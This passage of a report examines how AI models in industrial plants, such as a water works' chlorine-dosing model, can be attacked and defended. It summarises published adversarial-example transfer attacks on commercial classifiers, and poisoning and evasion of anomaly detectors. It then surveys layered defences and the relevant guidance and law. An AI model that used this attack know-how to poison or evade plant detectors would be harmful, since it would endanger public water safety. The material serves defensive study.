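An attacker can exploit these similarities by building an attack against their own model and using it on someone else's, which researchers call transfer. In a 2016 study, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow trained image classifiers through Amazon's and Google's commercial services without seeing the details of either. They sent each classifier 800 queries, used the answers to train a simple substitute, and altered images of handwritten digits until the substitute misread them. Amazon's classifier then misread 96 per cent of the altered images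 and Google's misread 89 per cent.

Transfer depended heavily on the type of model. In the same study, examples built against logistic regression, a simple linear method, also fooled a support vector machine about 91 per cent of the time, but a neural network only about 6 per cent of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes later research in which attacks transferred better between models with more similar structure, and in some cases fooled the second model every time.

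These figures are old and concern images, so they don't give a rate for plant data. The closest industrial evidence comes from Erba and colleagues, whose black-box evasion attacks defeated three kinds of neural-network detector on SWaT. Published success rates for defences are also probably somewhat too high, because defences have often done much worse than first reported when tested against attackers who adapt.

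### Layers of different kinds

Reactor designers distinguish between redundancy, independence and diversity, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* proposes applying the same distinctions to AI. Redundancy means having a spare. Independence means that one event can't disable both the original and the spare. Diversity means building the two differently, for instance with equipment from two manufacturers, in case one design has an unnoticed fault. A spare copy of a trained model provides redundancy but not independence or diversity.

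In *BALLAST*, the October 2026 paper described earlier, adding physical checks to a learned model cut the success rate of poisoning attacks from 78.5 to 12.1 per cent. About 15 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still got through, compared with 70 per cent in the example above.

The learned model is a neural network trained on five days of plant records. The mass balance doesn't use the network's output or learn from the records, so someone who poisons the records can't alter the mass balance.

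However, both parts rely on the plant's sensors and recorded commands, so the mass balance might add almost nothing against an intruder who falsifies these consistently. The published rate is for the mass balance and a second rule combined, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. The team used no physical PLCs or industrial switches, tested only one plant design and did not examine how real wear affects the check. A worn pump that delivers less than its rated flow would upset the balance without any attack.

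Other experiments described earlier suggest the same thing. Kravchik and colleagues found paired autoencoders much harder to poison together than separately, and in *OperAItor* fixed rules checked the smallest agent better than a second language model did. But nobody seems to have tested a learned detector, a fixed rule and a physical check against the same adaptive attacker and reported how many attacks passed each combination.

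### The case against adding layers

Some critics argue that extra layers can make a plant more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose faults spread quickly. Adding a safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where designers added zirconium late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of it came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

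Leveson objects to the calculation itself. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she discusses the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber, the flare tower and several instruments were all out of action or inadequate that night. A plant that is losing money and cutting maintenance can lose all its safeguards for the same reason, but an analyst who assumed independence would have judged this almost impossible. She also stresses that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because the designers didn't foresee how the components would affect one another.

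*BALLAST* contains an example of each problem. It compares several defences that confuse intruders by changing network addresses. One that changed them at random pushed the process outside its alarm limits 18 times in 50 runs, while a plant with no such defence always stayed within them. Another test simulated worn equipment that the learned model did not account for. The model blocked more address changes, and the share of an intruder's probes that the system flagged fell from 94 to as low as 78 per cent. *BALLAST* warns that such a plant loses security while still appearing safe.

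Practitioners have mostly replied by making layers simpler and more varied. Leveson's own work supports this. With Clark Turner, she investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An older machine had some of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks, a different kind of layer, prevented harm and so kept the faults hidden. The manufacturer trusted the software and left those interlocks out of the Therac-25. A plant should therefore investigate each occasion when a later layer has to act, even if nobody is hurt.

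Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow with examples of complex organisations that have few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited the low accident rates to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. These organisations also spend more on staff than a small water company can.

In the repeated programming experiment, a single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. So voting helped, even though the programs shared bugs. But if their failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in the million. An engineer who multiplied the programs' failure rates would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate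 by a factor of several hundred.

Some layers add more complexity to a plant than others. A second analyser wired to a relay that closes the outlet valve adds one instrument and one connection, whereas a second learned detector adds a server, an account, a supply of updates and more alarms to investigate. Before adding such a detector, the plant's operators should check whether something simpler would work as well. *BALLAST* acknowledges that it hasn't compared its neural network with a simple rule that allows changes only while the process is near its target.

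### Comparing the layers in pairs

An operator can look for shared failures by listing what each pair of layers has in common, which requires no probability estimates. The list should cover sensors, training data, underlying models, suppliers, networks, accounts, power, maintenance staff and written requirements. With n layers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the four layers behind the chlorine model form six pairs. The answers below are hypothetical.

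| Pair | What they share | An event that defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and minimum-dose rule | The outlet analyser | The analyser freezes |
| Detector and operator | The outlet analyser and the HMI | The analyser freezes, or the screens fail |
| Minimum-dose rule and operator | The outlet analyser and the chlorine pump | The analyser freezes, or the pump breaks down |
| Detector and safety system | The technician who calibrates their sensors | A contaminated calibration solution |
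| Minimum-dose rule and safety system | An engineering workstation | An intruder changes both sets of limits |
| Operator and safety system | The outlet valve | The valve sticks open |

One analyser appears in three of the six rows. A second analyser, with its own sampling pipe and a different calibration schedule, would make the layers in those three pairs much less dependent on each other. Adding a second learned detector instead would create four new pairs, and most of them would share the same analyser unless the detector used other data.

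Some items will be too expensive to separate, and it is then cautious to count the pair as a single layer against that event. This may understate the protection, since *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that giving a partly dependent layer no credit is too pessimistic and giving it full credit is too optimistic. But an operator who wants to claim more should have evidence from a test. At the water works, engineers could freeze the analyser's signal on the test bench, raise the chlorine demand and count how many of the four layers respond.

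## What operators are required to do and what they do

Few laws require an operator to check whether its safety layers share a weakness, or to protect a trained model in its own right. Most detailed advice on AI in plants is voluntary. Binding rules usually cover the plant's computers, the products it buys or the safety of its machines, and they apply to a model only when it is part of one of these. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act.

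### Guidance and standards

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published the guidance that deals most directly with AI in plants. They describe every action in it as voluntary. They ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need. They also want senior managers to commit to the work and everyone involved to know their role, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident.

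The US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* is binding only within the department. A July 2025 directive requires every part of the department to reach at least a "target" level of zero trust in both OT and IT. The OT document lists 84 activities for that level and 21 more for an advanced one. The department began introducing zero trust in its IT in 2022, but according to MeriTalk, it did not post the OT activities until November 2025.

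The activities apply to the department's own power grids, water treatment plants and factories, but not to the control systems inside weapons. A plant's owner may drop an activity that doesn't suit the site, such as receiving live threat reports where there is no outside connection, but has to document the reason.

These rules can apply to a model even where they do not mention AI. The Department of War uses the term "non-person entity" for any device, program or automated service with a digital identity, which would include the chlorine model. Owners have to list these entities, manage their certificates and deny them access by default. The rules also mention machine learning as a tool, in an advanced activity where owners consider using it to automate security work and manage risk. Software may propose changes to network segmentation in OT, but a person has to approve them.

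The document is unclear about Purdue level 3, where many industrial models run. The main text divides a plant into an operational layer (levels 4 and 5) and a process control layer (levels 0 to 2), which leaves out level 3. The glossary puts level 3 in the process control layer but lists historians, which are typical level 3 systems, in the operational layer. The owner of a model on a level 3 server would have to decide which layer the model belongs to.

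Other recent documents focus on networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* describes principles for connecting OT securely, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew up with CISA, the FBI and other partners in January 2026. The article lists predictive maintenance, one of the most common uses of AI in plants, among the reasons for the growth in connections. The zero trust guide that CISA and four US departments and agencies issued in April 2026 makes recommendations for conventional systems and does not discuss AI, although CISA had published its AI guidance less than five months earlier. An operator who wants to apply zero trust to an AI model therefore has to combine the two guides.

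The NSA published its own zero trust guidance for OT on 8 October 2026, mainly for national security systems, the Department of War's networks and defence contractors. MeriTalk notes that the announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Operators looking for later US guidance may need to search for both terms.

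NIST and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, have written more general documents on AI security. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST also proposed control overlays in August 2025, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as a predictive model or a single agent. ETSI's baseline requirements, which CISA lists among the top AI technical standards, contain 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal.

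| Document | Date | Legal force | What it adds for AI in plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, baseline requirements for AI | April 2025 | Voluntary standard | Security through the whole life of an AI system, in any industry |
| NIST, control overlays | August 2025 (concept paper) | Proposal | Security controls for particular uses of AI |
| Department of War, zero trust activities | November 2025 | Binding within the department | Identity and access rules that can cover models |
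| CISA and partners, AI in OT | December 2025 | Voluntary | Advice written specifically for AI in plants |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 (preliminary draft) | Voluntary | A general framework applied to AI |
| UK NCSC and partners, OT connectivity | January 2026 | Guidance | Principles for the connections that analytics and predictive maintenance need |
| CISA and partners, zero trust in OT | April 2026 | Recommendations | No specific advice on AI |
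| NSA, zero trust in OT | October 2026 | Guidance, no announced deadline | A warning about new attack surfaces |

### Where AI standards and plant standards fail to meet

CISA observes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. Plant standards, in turn, have gaps in their coverage of AI. The two parts of IEC 62443 that set technical requirements for systems and components date from 2013 and 2019, and neither sets requirements for training data or model accuracy.

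Some of their requirements still apply well to a model. The 2013 part requires a control system to validate any input that directly affects its actions, as the PLC does when it checks that the chlorine dose is within range. The same part requires a system to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. This second requirement is less useful against a poisoned model, because pumps and controllers keep operating normally while the model proposes a plausible but harmful dose.

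An operator who follows both kinds of standard still has some questions to answer alone.

| Question at the water works | AI standards | Plant standards |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Covered | Not covered |
| Who may change the dose setpoint? | General access control | Covered in detail |
| How long should a retrained model run in shadow mode? | No figure | No figure |
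| How poor may its doses become before the plant stops using it? | No figure | No figure |

CISA and its partners require operators to set their own thresholds for returning to a system without AI. This is reasonable because no international standard could give one figure for every process, but it means that two plants could both follow the guidance with very different limits, and an auditor would have little basis for preferring one of them.

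### European law

If the water works were in the European Union, four laws could affect its models.

| Law | Who has the main duties | When they apply | How it affects an industrial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider and the user of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Data quality, logs, human oversight, protection against poisoning and evasion |
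| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a digital product | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates and an SBOM for a product that contains the model |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer of a machine or safety component | 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | Through national laws, due by October 2024 | Risk management and incident reports for all the plant's systems |

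The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also changed other provisions, so operators should check the details below, which come from the 2024 text, against the current version.

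It isn't obvious whether the chlorine model is a safety component. The Act's definition covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people's health. The model seems to fit the second part, since a wrong dose can leave pathogens in the water. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that protect people or equipment directly and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A water works could argue that dosing is part of normal production, though relying on that argument would be risky when the model controls disinfection.

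Whether an anomaly detector counts as high-risk also depends on its purpose. The same introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a detector that looks for intruders in network traffic would not be subject to the high-risk duties, but one that also warns operators of dangerous chlorine levels might be.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take suitable measures against several of the attacks described earlier, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make those people aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify how much resistance to attack is enough.

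The plant that uses the system has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

A plant that develops a model for its own use under its own name counts as the provider, so the water works would have both sets of duties if it built the chlorine model in-house. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for a system that continues to learn in service, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. This is similar to approving a standard set of tests in advance for routine retraining. The exemption would not cover an unplanned change, such as giving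 the model a new input.

Providers of AI for critical infrastructure carry out the assessment themselves. The Machinery Regulation, however, requires an independent body to assess a component before sale if it performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The wording leaves room for dispute about whether the requirement covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

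The Cyber Resilience Act would affect the pump monitor more than the chlorine model. It applies to digital products that companies place on the market, so it covers the device and any cloud service from the manufacturer that the device needs to perform its functions, but not a model that the plant builds only for itself. Manufacturers generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and they must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting one.

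The law is written on the assumption that a manufacturer can remedy a vulnerability, but a weakness in a trained model is harder to fix. If a researcher shows that a small change to the vibration signal makes the monitor miss a worn bearing, retraining the model may not remove the weakness and could create others. The manufacturer might instead add a fixed alarm limit outside the model, which would reduce the danger without correcting the model itself. Regulators and courts will have to decide when that counts as a remedy.

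NIS2 applies to the operator whether or not the plant uses AI. A water company within its scope has to manage the risks to its network and information systems, including risks from suppliers. It also has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An attack that corrupts the chlorine model's data could count as significant if it disrupts the supply or causes considerable damage. If the safety system stops the attack first, the incident may be only a near miss, which the company can report voluntarily under NIS2.

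### Sector rules in the United States

US operators' duties depend mainly on their sector. Electricity has the most detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the federal energy regulator approves them. The standards cover network boundaries, access, suppliers and changes to systems. In June 2025 the regulator approved a standard that requires utilities to monitor traffic inside some of their protected networks for anomalies, with compliance dates several years later.

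NERC's standards do not depend on whether a program uses AI. A computer falls under the main definition if its failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Utilities must ignore redundant equipment, including backups, when they apply this test. A computer running a model that sets a large generator's output could meet the definition. One running a maintenance model that predicts failures 30 days ahead probably would not, unless it also had a more urgent task.

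Since 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has used a series of temporary directives to require major pipeline operators to separate their IT and OT networks, control access and monitor for intrusions. In July 2023, Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical sites lapse, so its rules no longer apply.

Water companies have fewer duties. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their equipment, including computers and automated systems, and to certify every five years that they have done so. It sets no minimum controls. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations challenged it in court. A US water company could therefore assess the risk from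 its chlorine model, leave the model on an open network, and break no specific federal cybersecurity rule. Greig's 2026 article on the attacks against water systems reports calls for CISA to make OT rules mandatory.

### What surveys show about practice

Many operators do not know enough about their AI to tell which rules apply. For about a quarter of the AI deployments in Michael Hoffman's SANS survey, respondents did not know whether the AI could write to control systems. A utility needs that information to apply NERC's 15-minute test, and a European plant needs it to judge whether a model is a safety component. Few respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey had mapped such effects either.

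Basic access controls are also incomplete. Christopher's 2025 survey for SANS attributed about half of the reported incidents to unauthorised external access. Only 13 per cent of respondents had fully introduced advanced protections for remote access, such as session recording. The questions were not about AI models, but these weaknesses matter for AI because a vendor who maintains a model usually needs remote access.

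The same survey offers some evidence that regulation helps. Regulated sites reported about as many incidents as others, but roughly half as many financial losses and safety effects. Regulation may have made them better prepared, but regulated sites are also often larger, with more money for security staff, so they might have done better than other sites even without the rules. The survey also relied on what respondents chose to report.

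Zero trust in OT still seems to be at an early stage, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a US industry event in December 2026, which MeriTalk covered, Walid Dimachkie of Appgate advised agencies just starting on zero trust to look for existing remote connections, including ones their security teams did not know about. He also noted that old equipment often lacks the computing power for security software. CISA acknowledges that installing an OT inventory tool on every part of a network may be too expensive, and suggests monitoring the most important segments instead. If the chlorine model's server is on a quiet, unmonitored segment, such an inventory could miss it.

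### Attacks on models in working plants

Public accounts of attacks on plants mostly concern conventional equipment. At the December event, Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT described attacks that summer on water systems in the US Midwest, which she said investigators had attributed to Iran. In MeriTalk's account, she did not mention AI models as targets. CISA's zero trust guide names five families of malware designed for OT, including Triton (listed as Trisis). All five target control equipment and the software around it, and none was built to attack a trained model.

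The evidence that attackers could manipulate industrial models comes from experiments. Kravchik and colleagues poisoned detectors with recorded data from SWaT, and Erba and colleagues evaded detectors on an industrial testbed. These studies show that such attacks are technically possible, but not how often anyone attempts them in a working plant.

Incident reports are a poor guide to that frequency. Many OT devices keep few logs, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct what data a model received. Operators may also blame bad results on drift or a dirty probe and never open a security investigation. Even when they find tampering, the usual categories may not show that a model was involved. Security staff commonly classify attacks on plants with MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attackers' methods in industrial control systems. They would probably record a frozen chlorine analyser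 as a false sensor message, whether the intruder wanted to deceive the operator or the model. CISA recommends also using MITRE's ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI.

The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act may lead to better records, although they cover only serious incidents, not every attempted attack. In the US, CISA's playbook for cooperation on AI security gives operators a voluntary way to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. A report would be much more useful to other plants if it included the model's version, the readings it received and the action it took.
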